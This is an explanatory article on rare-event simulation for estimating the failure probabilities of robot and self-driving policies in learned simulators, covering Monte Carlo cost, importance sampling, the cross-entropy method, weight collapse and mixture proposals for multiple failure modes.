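# Rare-event simulation and failure search in learned simulators

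## What does a failure probability in a learned simulator mean, and why is it hard to compute?

Rare-event simulation is a set of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that ordinary simulation almost never produces. Structural engineers have long used these methods. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) counts an event as rare if its probability is roughly one in a thousand or less, and its example systems include a bridge in a future earthquake and an aircraft in turbulence. Engineers now apply the same methods to cars, drones and robots controlled by a *policy*, a rule or trained network that chooses actions based on observations.

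A policy that is nearly good enough to deploy rarely fails, so its failures are hard to find in testing. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) cites an estimate that convincingly demonstrating a self-driving car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Simulation is cheaper than road testing, and nobody gets hurt. A *rollout* is one simulated episode of the policy, from start to end.

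Programmers traditionally wrote a simulator's rules by hand. In a *learned simulator*, at least one part (such as the behaviour of other drivers, the dynamics of a robot, or the camera images) comes from a model fitted to recorded data. This can make the simulator more realistic, or make it possible to build one where nobody could write the rules. But a failure probability computed in a learned simulator describes the fitted model, which may be wrong about the events that lead to failure.

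### From a rollout to a probability

Call everything random in a rollout the *scenario*, X: the starting conditions, the disturbances, what other agents do. The *base distribution*, p0, assigns probabilities to scenarios and is meant to represent normal operation. A *safety score*, f, turns each rollout into a single number that is low when the rollout is dangerous. Failure means that the score falls to a threshold γ or below, and the failure probability is

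p = P(f(X) ≤ γ), with X drawn from p0.

O'Kelly and colleagues score a highway rollout by its shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if the vehicles kept their current motion. In aviation, a common failure is the near mid-air collision, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

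The failure probability p depends on both the policy and the base distribution. A car with the same software can have a tiny failure probability in light traffic and a much larger one in heavy rain. Corso and colleagues note that experts can specify the base distribution or engineers can learn it from data. Either way, someone has to justify the choice. O'Kelly and colleagues say that p is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the base distribution of road conditions and human driving.

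### Three kinds of learned simulator

The most conservative design keeps ordinary physics and learns only how other agents behave. O'Kelly and colleagues ran their car in a conventional physics engine with rendered camera images, and learned the surrounding drivers' behavior from videos of US highway traffic. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network produces driving actions, a second learns to distinguish them from recorded human actions, and training rewards the first for actions that the second misclassifies. They trained several such driver networks and fitted a normal distribution to their weights, the numbers that determine a network's behavior. In each rollout, the simulator randomly draws a set of weights from this distribution, starting positions and speeds for the vehicles, and, at every step, each driver's action from the probabilities that the network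 outputs.

A second design, the *world model*, learns the dynamics instead of using hand-written physics. It predicts the next state or image from the current one and an action. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a world model for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model represents the robot's state as 45 numbers (body speed, tilt, joint angles and so on), takes in 12 joint commands, and predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small error can grow along the rollout.

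World models often contain randomness of their own. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to find failures of policies for parking, humanoid balance and driving. Each test starts from a configuration, such as a parking layout. At every step, the model samples a new latent vector, a list of internal numbers representing whatever the configuration leaves open. It also keeps the same random selection of the network's units switched off throughout the rollout. The same parking layout can therefore end in a crash in one imagined episode and a successful park in the next. DreamTest also learns to imitate the policy's actions and uses this imitation in place of the real policy during imagined episodes, so any failure it finds is at first only a failure of the imitation.

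Some learned simulators predict video instead of a state. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a planned sequence of robot poses, the model generates future frames by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The policy reacts to those frames, and the loop continues for eight seconds. The starting noise varies between runs, but the main comparison used a fixed set of 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions instead of drawing them from a base distribution. The resulting success rate is an average over that set, and it approximates the probability of success in normal operation only to the extent that the set resembles the robot's ordinary work.

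Some of this randomness represents variation in the world, such as whether a driver brakes, and some represents ignorance about the world, such as the draw of network weights, which reflects doubt about which fitted model is right. Beck and Zuev allow both into X and mention that engineers have called the result a "robust" probability. Combining them is legitimate, but it hides the distinction between them. Suppose there are 100 equally plausible models of the other drivers. If the policy fails once in 100,000 rollouts under every model, p is 1 in 100,000. It is also 1 in 100,000 if the policy never fails under 99 of the models and fails once in 1,000 rollouts under the last. In the second case the sensible next step is to find out whether the last model is the true one, but p alone doesn't show which case applies.

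### The cost of counting

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, which means drawing N scenarios from the base distribution, running the rollouts, and dividing the number of failures by N. Beck and Zuev set out in full the short calculation that shows why estimating p this way is hard.

Let I equal 1 if a rollout fails and 0 if it does not. Its mean is p. Because I squared is the same as I, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent rollouts leaves the mean at p and divides the variance by N. The *relative error* of an estimate is its error divided by the true value, so its typical size is the standard deviation over p:

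√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

For small p this is close to 1/√(Np). Setting it equal to a target e and solving for N gives

N ≈ 1/(p e²).

Np is the expected number of failures, so the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, no matter how many simulation runs it takes to observe them.

As a simple example, suppose the scenario is a single disturbance X, such as the strength of a gust on a suitable scale, with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The policy handles every gust up to 4.265 and fails above that, so we can use f(X) = 4.265 − X as the safety score, with a threshold of 0. The failure probability p is the probability that X exceeds 4.265, which is about 1 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo then performs as follows.

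| Rollouts | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

In the first row's case, an engineer who runs 10,000 rollouts will most likely see no failures and report an estimate of zero, which *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats as a substantial error. The usual accuracy check also fails, because p is unknown in practice and the error formula uses the estimate instead. When the estimate is zero, the formula divides by zero.

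Xu and colleagues mention that a single test can occupy a simulator for tens of seconds. At ten seconds each, ten million rollouts would take a little over three years on one machine. In the video simulator, ten million eight-second episodes would amount to two and a half years of footage, and Choromanski and colleagues had people score each episode by eye. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure of ten million for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 at 10% error, and judge it prohibitive for a single image classifier, let alone for long conversations with a language model.

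With plain Monte Carlo, a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many rollouts to estimate to the same relative accuracy. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) gives a runway example simple enough to have an exact formula for its failure probability, which is about 4 in 10 trillion. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 250 trillion rollouts to estimate that probability to within 10%.

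Plain Monte Carlo's accuracy, however, does not depend on how many random variables a scenario contains or on the shape of the region where failures lie, as Beck and Zuev stress. A scenario with ten thousand random numbers needs no more rollouts than the one-gust example if p is the same. So when rollouts take little compute, plain Monte Carlo is the benchmark for more sophisticated methods. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) used ten million plain samples to compute its reference probabilities and gave each competing method 50,000 per trial. Importance sampling, one of those methods, draws scenarios from an altered distribution in which failures are frequent, then corrects for the change.

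### Finding a failure is a different task

Many tools that steer rollouts towards failure do not compute a failure probability. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario in which the policy fails. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing scenario with the highest probability density under the base distribution. Failure probability estimation computes p.

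In the gust example, a single rollout with a gust of 5 completes the first task, because the policy fails. The likeliest failure is a gust just above 4.265, because the normal density falls as gusts get stronger. Neither result gives p, which is 1 in 100,000. Computing p requires adding up the probability of all the failing scenarios, and a search that stops at one of them has not measured the probability of the failures near it or elsewhere. Missing the failures elsewhere is a problem in practice. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticises falsification methods for tending to settle on a single *failure mode*, a group of failures with the same cause, when the policy may have several.

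DreamTest searches for failures, but its scores are easy to mistake for failure probabilities. For each configuration, it outputs a score between 0 and 1, averaged over several imagined episodes. This score is at best the failure probability for that configuration alone. A search algorithm then picks configurations with high scores, regardless of how often they would occur in normal operation, so an average over the picked configurations would not estimate p. Picking them this way still suits DreamTest's purpose, since Xu and colleagues count new failures and confirm each one in the original simulator.

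A developer who wants to fix bugs needs to find failing scenarios (falsification) and can often do without the failure probability p. A regulator deciding whether to allow the policy on the road needs to know how often it fails. She learns little from one more failing scenario, because almost any policy fails in some scenario.

### Sampling error and model error

Write p_M for the failure probability in the learned simulator and p_R for the one in reality, in the kind of operation that the base distribution is meant to represent. If p̂ is the estimate from a batch of rollouts, then

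p̂ − p_R = (p̂ − p_M) + (p_M − p_R).

The first bracket is *sampling error*, which comes from running finitely many rollouts and is the only error the table above covers. The second is *model error*, which does not depend on N. Suppose that p_M is 1 in 100,000 while p_R is 3 in 100,000. Ten million rollouts will give an estimate within about 10% of p_M, and a billion will give one within about 1%. Both estimates are about a third of p_R, but the second looks more trustworthy. A faster estimation method reduces the time needed to estimate p_M but does not reduce the gap between p_M and p_R.

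Model error can make the estimated failure probability too high or too low. Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a robot policy in generated video and on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. In one generated clip, an object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling something else. The study measured common failures on short tasks, which are far more frequent than 1 in 100,000.

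The opposite error, a p_M that is too low, is more dangerous, and Singh's audit describes conditions that could produce it. The recording that came with the ANYmal model covers 200 seconds of walking without a fall. In an imagined rollout, a separate learned predictor labels the falls. Singh trained new simulators from scratch on that recording, so their predictors had no example of a fall to learn from. Every one of these simulators produced policies that fell or stood still in a *reference environment*, the trusted system used to check a learned simulator (here a physics model that Singh built by hand, not a real robot). Counting falls inside such a simulator could give a p_M close to zero for a policy that cannot walk, and more rollouts would reduce the sampling error without correcting the estimate.

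## How do importance sampling and the cross-entropy method estimate it?

In importance sampling, the engineer draws scenarios from an altered distribution called the *proposal distribution*, q. Because q makes failures common, she counts each failure with a weight below 1.

### The estimator

As before, p is the average under the base distribution of I(x), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

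p = ∫ I(x) p0(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p0(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q. The quantity being averaged is I(x) times the *importance weight*, w(x) = p0(x)/q(x). So the engineer draws N scenarios X1, …, XN from q, runs the rollouts, and computes

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(Xi) w(Xi).

The estimator p̂ is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly p for any N, provided that q(x) is zero only where I(x)p0(x) is zero (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*). So q must be able to produce every failing scenario that the base distribution can produce. It may leave out safe scenarios, since they add nothing to the sum.

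The gust example from the previous section shows what happens when q breaks this condition. The policy fails for any gust above 4.265, and p is 1 in 100,000. Suppose an engineer guesses that failures begin at 4.5 and draws gusts evenly between 4.5 and 6. Every rollout fails, and the estimate settles at 3.4 in a million, about a third of p, because she never draws gusts between 4.265 and 4.5. More rollouts would make the estimate look more precise but would not reveal the missing failures. If she drew gusts between 4 and 6 instead, she would miss only those above 6, which account for about 0.01% of p.

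Covering the failures makes the estimator unbiased but not necessarily accurate. Its variance is

(E_q[I(X) w(X)²] − p²) / N,

where E_q means the average under q. A good proposal makes failures frequent and gives them all similar, small weights. A bad one gives a few failures enormous weights, and then the estimate depends on whether one of those happens to come up. Importance sampling can turn an intractable problem into an easy one, but Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that it can also give infinite variance.

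### The zero-variance proposal

The variance would be zero if every draw from q were a failure and every failure had the same weight, c. That requires q(x) = p0(x)/c on the failing scenarios and q(x) = 0 elsewhere. Since a probability density must integrate to 1, and p0 integrates to p over the failing scenarios, c has to equal p. The ideal proposal is therefore

q*(x) = I(x) p0(x) / p,

which is the base distribution conditioned on failure. With this proposal a single rollout would return p exactly.

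The engineer cannot use q* directly, because its formula contains p, the number she is trying to find. She also doesn't know in advance which scenarios fail, so she cannot write down I(x). Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) point out in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that changes a scenario in small random steps, can draw approximately from q* without knowing p. But every draw then has the same unknown weight, so the engineer learns what failures look like but not how often they happen.

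Still, q* is a useful target. In the gust example, it is the normal density with everything below 4.265 cut off and the rest multiplied by 100,000. A normal distribution centred a little above 4.265 resembles it fairly well, and is easy to sample from and has a density that is easy to compute. The cross-entropy method searches a simple family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, for the member closest to q*.

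### Choosing the closest proposal

Reuven Rubinstein of the Technion developed the cross-entropy method to estimate rare-event probabilities. According to Kroese and colleagues, he began in 1997 by looking for the proposal distribution that minimizes the variance of the estimate, then switched to a criterion that is easier to compute in papers from 1999 and 2001. He and Dirk Kroese published a book on the method in 2004. Courses on autonomous systems now cover the subject too, and *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches failure probability estimation alongside falsification.

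Rubinstein's easier criterion is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(q*, q) = E_q*[ln(q*(X)/q(X))].

The divergence D(q*, q) is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It generally differs from D(q, q*). With q* first, the divergence becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to scenarios that are common under q*, which is the mistake an importance sampler most needs to avoid.

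Minimising the divergence turns out not to require p. The logarithm splits into ln q*(X) − ln q(X), and the choice of q affects only the second term, so the task is to maximise E_q*[ln q(X)]. Substituting the formula for q* turns this into E_p0[I(X) ln q(X)]/p, and dividing by a constant does not change which q is best. An engineer who already has rollouts from some earlier proposal can estimate this average with importance weights, and choose the q that maximises

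Σ I(Xi) w(Xi) ln q(Xi).

This is a maximum likelihood fit to the failures she has seen, with each failure weighted by p0 divided by the density it was sampled from.

For many common families the solution is a short formula. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, give it for the normal family. The new mean m and covariance matrix S are the weighted mean and covariance of the failing scenarios:

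m = Σ wi xi / Σ wi

S = Σ wi (xi − m)(xi − m)ᵀ / Σ wi

There is no such formula for minimising the variance directly. El Masri and colleagues add that the problem is not convex, so a numerical search may stop at a poor solution.

### The algorithm

All this presupposes some failures to fit to. A thousand rollouts from the base distribution in the gust example contain 0.01 failures on average. The cross-entropy method gets round this by starting with an easier definition of failure and tightening it in rounds. In the form that de Boer and colleagues give, restated for a safety score that is low when a rollout is dangerous, the steps are:

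1. Set the first proposal equal to p0. Choose a number of rollouts per round and a fraction ρ, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.
2. Draw scenarios from the current proposal, run them, and sort them by safety score.
3. Find the score that cuts off the worst fraction ρ of the rollouts (the ρ-quantile) and use it as a provisional threshold. If it is already below the real threshold γ, use γ.
4. Give each rollout at or below the threshold the weight p0(x) divided by the current proposal's density, and refit the proposal to these rollouts.
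5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round has used γ itself.
6. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute p̂ from that batch.

Step 6 needs a fresh batch because the rollouts used for fitting came from earlier proposals and q was tuned to them.

The weights in step 4 make each round fit the worst rollouts under the base distribution. Without them, it would fit the worst rollouts under the current proposal, which is already tilted towards danger. De Boer and colleagues also describe the unweighted version, as an optimisation method. In many of their applications, its proposal narrowed until it produced only one scenario. That is acceptable when the goal is to find the most extreme scenario, but it makes the proposal useless for estimating a probability.

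Practitioners often adjust this procedure. For example, O'Kelly and colleagues blended each refitted proposal with the previous one in an 80 to 20 ratio. They also kept the proposal from the round with the lowest ρ-quantile instead of the last one, and found that this consistently worked better.

### A worked run

In the gust example with ρ = 0.1, the safety score is 4.265 − X and the real threshold is 0. The proposals are normal distributions with variance fixed at 1, so only the mean changes. The table shows the values a run approaches as the number of rollouts per round grows. With 1,000 rollouts per round, a run's values would scatter around these.

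| Round | Mean of q | Rollouts that really fail | 10% quantile of the score | Threshold used | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% | 2.98 | 2.98 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.6% | 1.23 | 1.23 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 17% | −0.33 | 0 | 4.48 |
| Final batch | 4.48 | 58% | – | 0 | – |

In round 1 the strongest tenth of the gusts are those above 1.28. They came from the base distribution, so their weights are all 1, and their plain average is 1.75. In round 2 the strongest tenth lie above 3.04, and now the weights differ. For a proposal with mean μ the weight is

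w(x) = exp(μ²/2 − μx),

so with μ = 1.75 a gust of 3.1 counts nearly five times as much as a gust of 4. The weighted average is 3.32. In round 3 more than a tenth of the rollouts fail outright, so the quantile falls below the real threshold and the algorithm uses 0. The refitted mean, 4.48, is the average gust among real failures.

More than half the rollouts fail under the final proposal, but the weights reduce the estimate. A failure with a gust of 4.265 counts as 0.000115 of a failure, and one with a gust of 5 counts as 0.0000043. Averaging these weights over the whole batch, with zeros for the rollouts that succeed, gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

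How many rollouts does the final batch need? For a normal proposal with mean μ and variance 1, the average of I(X)w(X)² works out as

exp(μ²) × P(Z > 4.265 + μ),

where Z is standard normal. At μ = 4.48 this equals 5.8p². Subtracting p² leaves 4.8p², so the relative error with N rollouts is √(4.8/N). Setting that to 10% gives N ≈ 480, against ten million for plain Monte Carlo.

Minimising the divergence instead of the variance adds very few rollouts here. The variance is smallest at a mean of 4.38, which would need about 478 rollouts. The mean doesn't have to be exactly right either, since the batch would need about 600 at μ = 5. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, prove a more general result for normally distributed scenarios whose failures form a convex region (one without dents or gaps). If the engineer centres her proposal at a distance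 d from the most likely failure, their upper bound on the average squared weight grows by a factor of exp(d²). This factor is 1.3 at a distance of 0.5, 2.7 at 1 and 55 at 2, so a roughly right proposal is good enough, but a badly wrong one can require many more rollouts.

Fixing the variance at 1 was deliberate. The closed-form update would have set it to 0.042, because real failures cluster just above 4.265. A normal distribution that narrow has a much thinner tail than the base distribution, so very strong gusts get very large weights. The estimator's variance is infinite whenever the proposal's variance is less than half the base distribution's. In this example, the practical effect would be small. The narrow proposal draws a gust above 5.3 only about three times in 100,000, and such gusts make up 0.6% of p, so most estimates would be slightly low. In other problems, the neglected tail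 can hold much more of the probability, and the sampled batch may contain no sign of the problem.

The weights also let the engineer estimate the failure probability under a different base distribution without new rollouts. Suppose the standard deviation of the gusts should be 1.1 instead of 1. She puts the new density in the numerator of each weight and recalculates the estimate from the same 480 rollouts, with an error of about 9%. The new failure probability is 5.3 in 100,000, more than five times the old one. A 10% error in the spread of the base distribution, which might be hard to notice in recorded data, therefore matters far more here than the 10% sampling error.

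### The cost of fitting

The figure of 480 excludes the rollouts used to fit the proposal. Three rounds of 1,000 bring the total to 3,480, which is still about 2,900 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs. At ten seconds per rollout, the whole procedure takes about ten hours, while plain Monte Carlo would take about three years.

Whether another round of fitting is worthwhile depends on the accuracy the engineer needs. If she stopped after round 2 and used the proposal with mean 3.32, her final batch would need about 920 rollouts instead of 480 for 10% accuracy. Round 3 uses 1,000 rollouts to save 440, so it isn't worth running at that accuracy. For 1% accuracy, both final batches are a hundred times larger, and round 3 saves about 44,000 rollouts.

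De Boer and colleagues estimate the probability that the shortest route through a small network with five random edge lengths has a length of at least 2. They fitted the proposal with only five rounds of 1,000 samples, and a final 100,000 samples gave an estimate of 1.34 in 100,000 with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo took 100 million samples to reach the same error. Fitting raised the mean length of the first edge from 0.25 to 1.69 but that of the third only from 0.10 to 0.13, because long routes in this network hardly depend on the third edge.

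Fitting the proposal can also take more rollouts than the final estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted one proposal with 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, or 500,000 in total, and then used 100,000 for the estimate. Comparing only the final batch with plain Monte Carlo would leave out five sixths of the rollouts.

Using too few draws to fit the proposal can make the estimate badly wrong, though. Kroese and colleagues show this by estimating the probability of at least 48 heads from 80 coins that each land heads one time in ten. They used 10,000 draws in each of five fitting rounds and 50,000 in the final batch. A typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with a relative error of 30% as estimated from that batch. The true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, so the estimate was more than five of its own standard errors too low. The fitted proposal was not close enough to q*, which was hard to detect from the final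 batch. They say that using 100,000 draws in each fitting round would improve the result considerably.

They also fitted the proposal to 10,000 draws made approximately from q* by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an error of 1%. Simulated coin flips take almost no computing time, but this approach may be much less attractive when each step of the chain requires a rollout. El Masri and colleagues caution that the chain can need a large simulation budget when there are many variables.

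The estimator is unbiased for any proposal q that covers the failures, so after a small change to the policy, the engineer can reuse the fitted proposal and run only a new final batch. The danger is that the change has created failures in regions the old proposal rarely samples.

### What can be randomised in a learned simulator

The scenario in the gust example was one number, but a rollout in a learned simulator depends on many random draws. The engineer has to decide which of them to sample from q and which to sample from their original distributions.

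Starting states are the simplest to alter. O'Kelly and colleagues drew the vehicles' initial positions from a 40-metre stretch of each lane and their speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. They used beta distributions, which are bell-like curves confined to a fixed range. Their proposals were also beta distributions over the same ranges, so the cross-entropy method could make some starting positions more frequent but could not rule any out, which keeps the estimator unbiased. The fitted proposal boxed the tested car in and made the cars behind it 20% faster.

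They also altered the weights of the learned driver network. The proposal could shift the mean of each of the 404 weights in the network's last layer by at most 0.01, which kept the importance weights numerically manageable and the drivers' behavior reasonably human. Shifting the means steers the rollouts towards driver models that cause crashes. It can also show whether the failures occur under every plausible driver model or only a few. If most of the weighted failures come from similar sampled networks, the engineer knows which models to check against real traffic.

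Both kinds of draw happen once, before the rollout begins, whereas disturbances come at every time step. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that responds to the current state by choosing, for example, the other vehicles' actions or the sensor noise. The method adjusts these choices after each step instead of after a batch of rollouts, so it is related to the cross-entropy method but is not an instance of it. In a small grid world where the policy failed about four times in 1,000, its estimate settled after some 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 for plain Monte Carlo. Failures in this test were not very rare, which made the estimate easy to check.

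World models also have random latent noise, such as DreamTest's latent vectors or the starting noise of the Veo simulator. In principle, an engineer could draw this noise from a proposal too, because its original distribution is known. Latent noise may be harder to interpret than a gust or a braking car, since a shift in the noise that produces a crash need not correspond to anything that happens on a road.

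In every case, the engineer must be able to compute the density of what she alters. If a simulator returns rollouts but doesn't give access to the probabilities behind them, she can use plain Monte Carlo but no method that relies on importance weights. Xu, Huang and colleagues call their setting a grey box because they assume that the disturbance distribution is known and adjustable, while the rest of the simulator can stay opaque.

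### The weight of a whole rollout

When disturbances arrive at every step, the scenario is a starting state s0 followed by a sequence of disturbances x1, …, xT. Lipkis and Agogino write the density of such a rollout as a product over its time steps. If st is the state in which disturbance xt arrives, then

p0(X) = p0(s0) × p0(x1 | s1) × … × p0(xT | sT),

where the bar means "given". The proposal has the same form with q in place of p0, so the importance weight of the whole rollout is also a product:

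w(X) = [p0(s0)/q(s0)] × [p0(x1 | s1)/q(x1 | s1)] × … × [p0(xT | sT)/q(xT | sT)].

Anything the engineer did not alter has the same density in the weight's numerator and denominator, so it cancels. If she changes only the starting states, the weight is the factor for s0, however long the rollout lasts. The policy's decisions cancel too, so she can test a policy without being able to inspect how it works. In the highway simulator, the drivers draw each action at random from their network's output. Once the network is fixed, those draws follow the same rule under p0 and q, so they also cancel.

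Small differences between the factors at each step compound over a long rollout. If each of 50 steps contributes a factor of 0.8, the rollout's weight is 0.000014. If each contributes 0.9, the weight is 0.005, about 360 times as large. Programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying, as O'Kelly and colleagues did, so that the computer doesn't round tiny numbers to zero, but this doesn't make the weights any more equal. QuantEcon's *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* shows that a ratio accumulated over many steps has a very skewed distribution with a long tail. A handful of rollouts can then supply almost the entire estimate.

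## What if failures depend on many variables or come in several kinds?

The gust example had one random number and one way to fail. A simulated flight can involve more than a thousand random numbers, and a policy can fail for several unrelated reasons. Having many variables tends to make the importance weights very unequal, which is usually visible in the results. If there are several failure modes, the estimate can be far too low even when every accuracy check looks fine.

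### Weight collapse

*Weight collapse* means that a few rollouts carry almost all the weight. The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, computed here from the weights of the failures:

ESS = (Σ wi)² / Σ wi².

If all the failures have the same weight, the ESS equals the number of failures. If there are ten failures and one has 360 times the weight of each of the others, the ESS is 1.05. The relative error that the engineer estimates from her batch is √(1/ESS − 1/N). In the worked run of the cross-entropy method, the final 480 rollouts contained about 278 failures with an ESS of about 83, which gives the 10% error.

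Having many variables does not by itself increase the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the policy fails when the sum of 50 gusts, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 4.265. The best shifted proposal adds 0.63 to the mean of every gust. The weight then depends only on the sum, so 480 rollouts are still enough.

Irrelevant variables do harm through errors in the proposal. An engineer who doesn't know which variables matter has to fit a mean for every variable. If the fitted mean of an irrelevant variable is off by ε, that variable multiplies the average squared weight by exp(ε²), and d such variables multiply it by exp(dε²). Fitting to 100 equally weighted failures gives a typical ε of 0.1. Adding irrelevant variables to the gust example then has the following effect.

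| Irrelevant variables | Factor on the average squared weight | Rollouts for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 610 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 770 |
| 500 | 148 | 86,000 |
| 1,200 | 163,000 | 94 million |

In the last row, importance sampling needs nine times as many rollouts as plain Monte Carlo.

### A failure mode that the sampler never visits

Suppose the policy also fails when a gust from the opposite direction is below −4.265. By symmetry, p doubles to 2 in 100,000. If the engineer keeps her proposal centred at 4.48, her 480 rollouts still give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, with an estimated error of 10% and an ESS of 83. The estimate is half the true value, but she can't tell this from her batch.

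The estimator is still unbiased, but only because huge, extremely rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates. The proposal produces a gust below −4.265 about once in a billion billion rollouts, and that failure would have a weight of at least 4.5 trillion. No practical run would include one, so unbiasedness no longer helps.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. The system it considers fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred at γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the relative variance computed from the batch very probably grows only in proportion to γ. When k is below 1, the sampler misses the more likely failure mode. With k = 0.8 in the gust example, the policy also fails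 below −3.41 and p is about 33 in 100,000, but the engineer would still report 1 in 100,000.

The same thing happens when the cross-entropy method chooses the proposal. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested the method on a pendulum that random torques can tip over to the left or to the right. The fitted proposal pushed in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

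### Mixture proposals

The direct remedy is a proposal with a component for each failure mode:

q(x) = α1 q1(x) + … + αJ qJ(x),

where the shares αj add up to 1. For each rollout, the engineer picks a component at random according to these shares and draws the scenario from it. The weight uses the density of the whole mixture, whichever component produced the scenario. In the two-sided gust example, an equal mixture of normals centred at 4.48 and −4.48 again needs about 480 rollouts. A single normal centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4.5 would also reach both sides, but it would need about 2,000.

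It is often sensible to make the base distribution itself one of the components, with a share α. Then q(x) is at least αp0(x) everywhere, so

w(x) = p0(x)/q(x) ≤ 1/α.

With α = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance of the estimate is at most p/(αN), roughly that of plain Monte Carlo with a tenth of the rollouts. In the one-sided gust example, using α = 0.1 raises the number of rollouts only from 480 to about 540.

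Bounded weights limit the damage from a missed failure mode, but they don't make it likely to be found. Of 480 rollouts, about 48 would come from the base distribution, and the chance that any of them lands in the missed region is about 1 in 2,000. If one did, it would have a weight of 10 and push the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 2%, an error large enough for the engineer to notice.

Arief and colleagues use a mixture with one component centred on each *dominating point*. For normally distributed scenarios, a dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of scenario space. Together, the points must be chosen so that every failure lies on the far side of a flat boundary drawn through at least one of them. They prove that a mixture covering all the dominating points is efficient, meaning that the required number of rollouts grows only polynomially in log(1/p). Omitting a point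 can bring back the hidden underestimate of p.

Some problems have too many dominating points to list. In one test, five random variables cause a failure whenever their combined distance from the origin is large enough, in any direction, so there are infinitely many dominating points. The cross-entropy method underestimated the failure probability of about 1 in 85 million with mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normals, even though its estimated errors were small. Mixtures with more components came closer.

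Fitting can also miss a failure mode even when the mixture has enough components to cover it. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-variable problem with three failure regions, checked against 100 million plain samples. One of the competing mixtures had thin tails, never sampled the third region during fitting, and gave biased estimates. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) use "niching", a technique from evolutionary optimisation that keeps a separate group of candidates around each optimum so that the best group does not displace the others. They report that their estimator consistently avoided the breakdowns of existing methods on several problems with more than one failure mode. They tested it on numerical examples from reliability analysis, so its performance on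 long rollouts of a learned policy is an open question.

### Proposals that depend on the state

A rollout with 200 time steps and six disturbances per step contains 1,200 random numbers. Delecki and colleagues fit a single rule, q(x | s), that gives a distribution for the next disturbance x when the system is in state s, rather than fitting one distribution over all 1,200 numbers at once. The distribution is normal, and its mean and covariance come from two small neural networks. The weight of a rollout is still the product of the ratios at each step.

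A proposal that depends on the state can also cover several failure modes without a mixture. In the pendulum problem, the fitted rule pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. A proposal that ignores the state must either favor one direction or be wide enough to include both.

Fitting the rule requires examples of failures, which are rare at the start. The algorithm therefore replaces the failure indicator with a smooth curve, so that near misses also get a little weight. It keeps a set of rollouts and generates new candidates from the current rule. Each candidate replaces an old rollout with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old rollouts under the smoothed target. The algorithm then refits the rule to the updated set and repeats.

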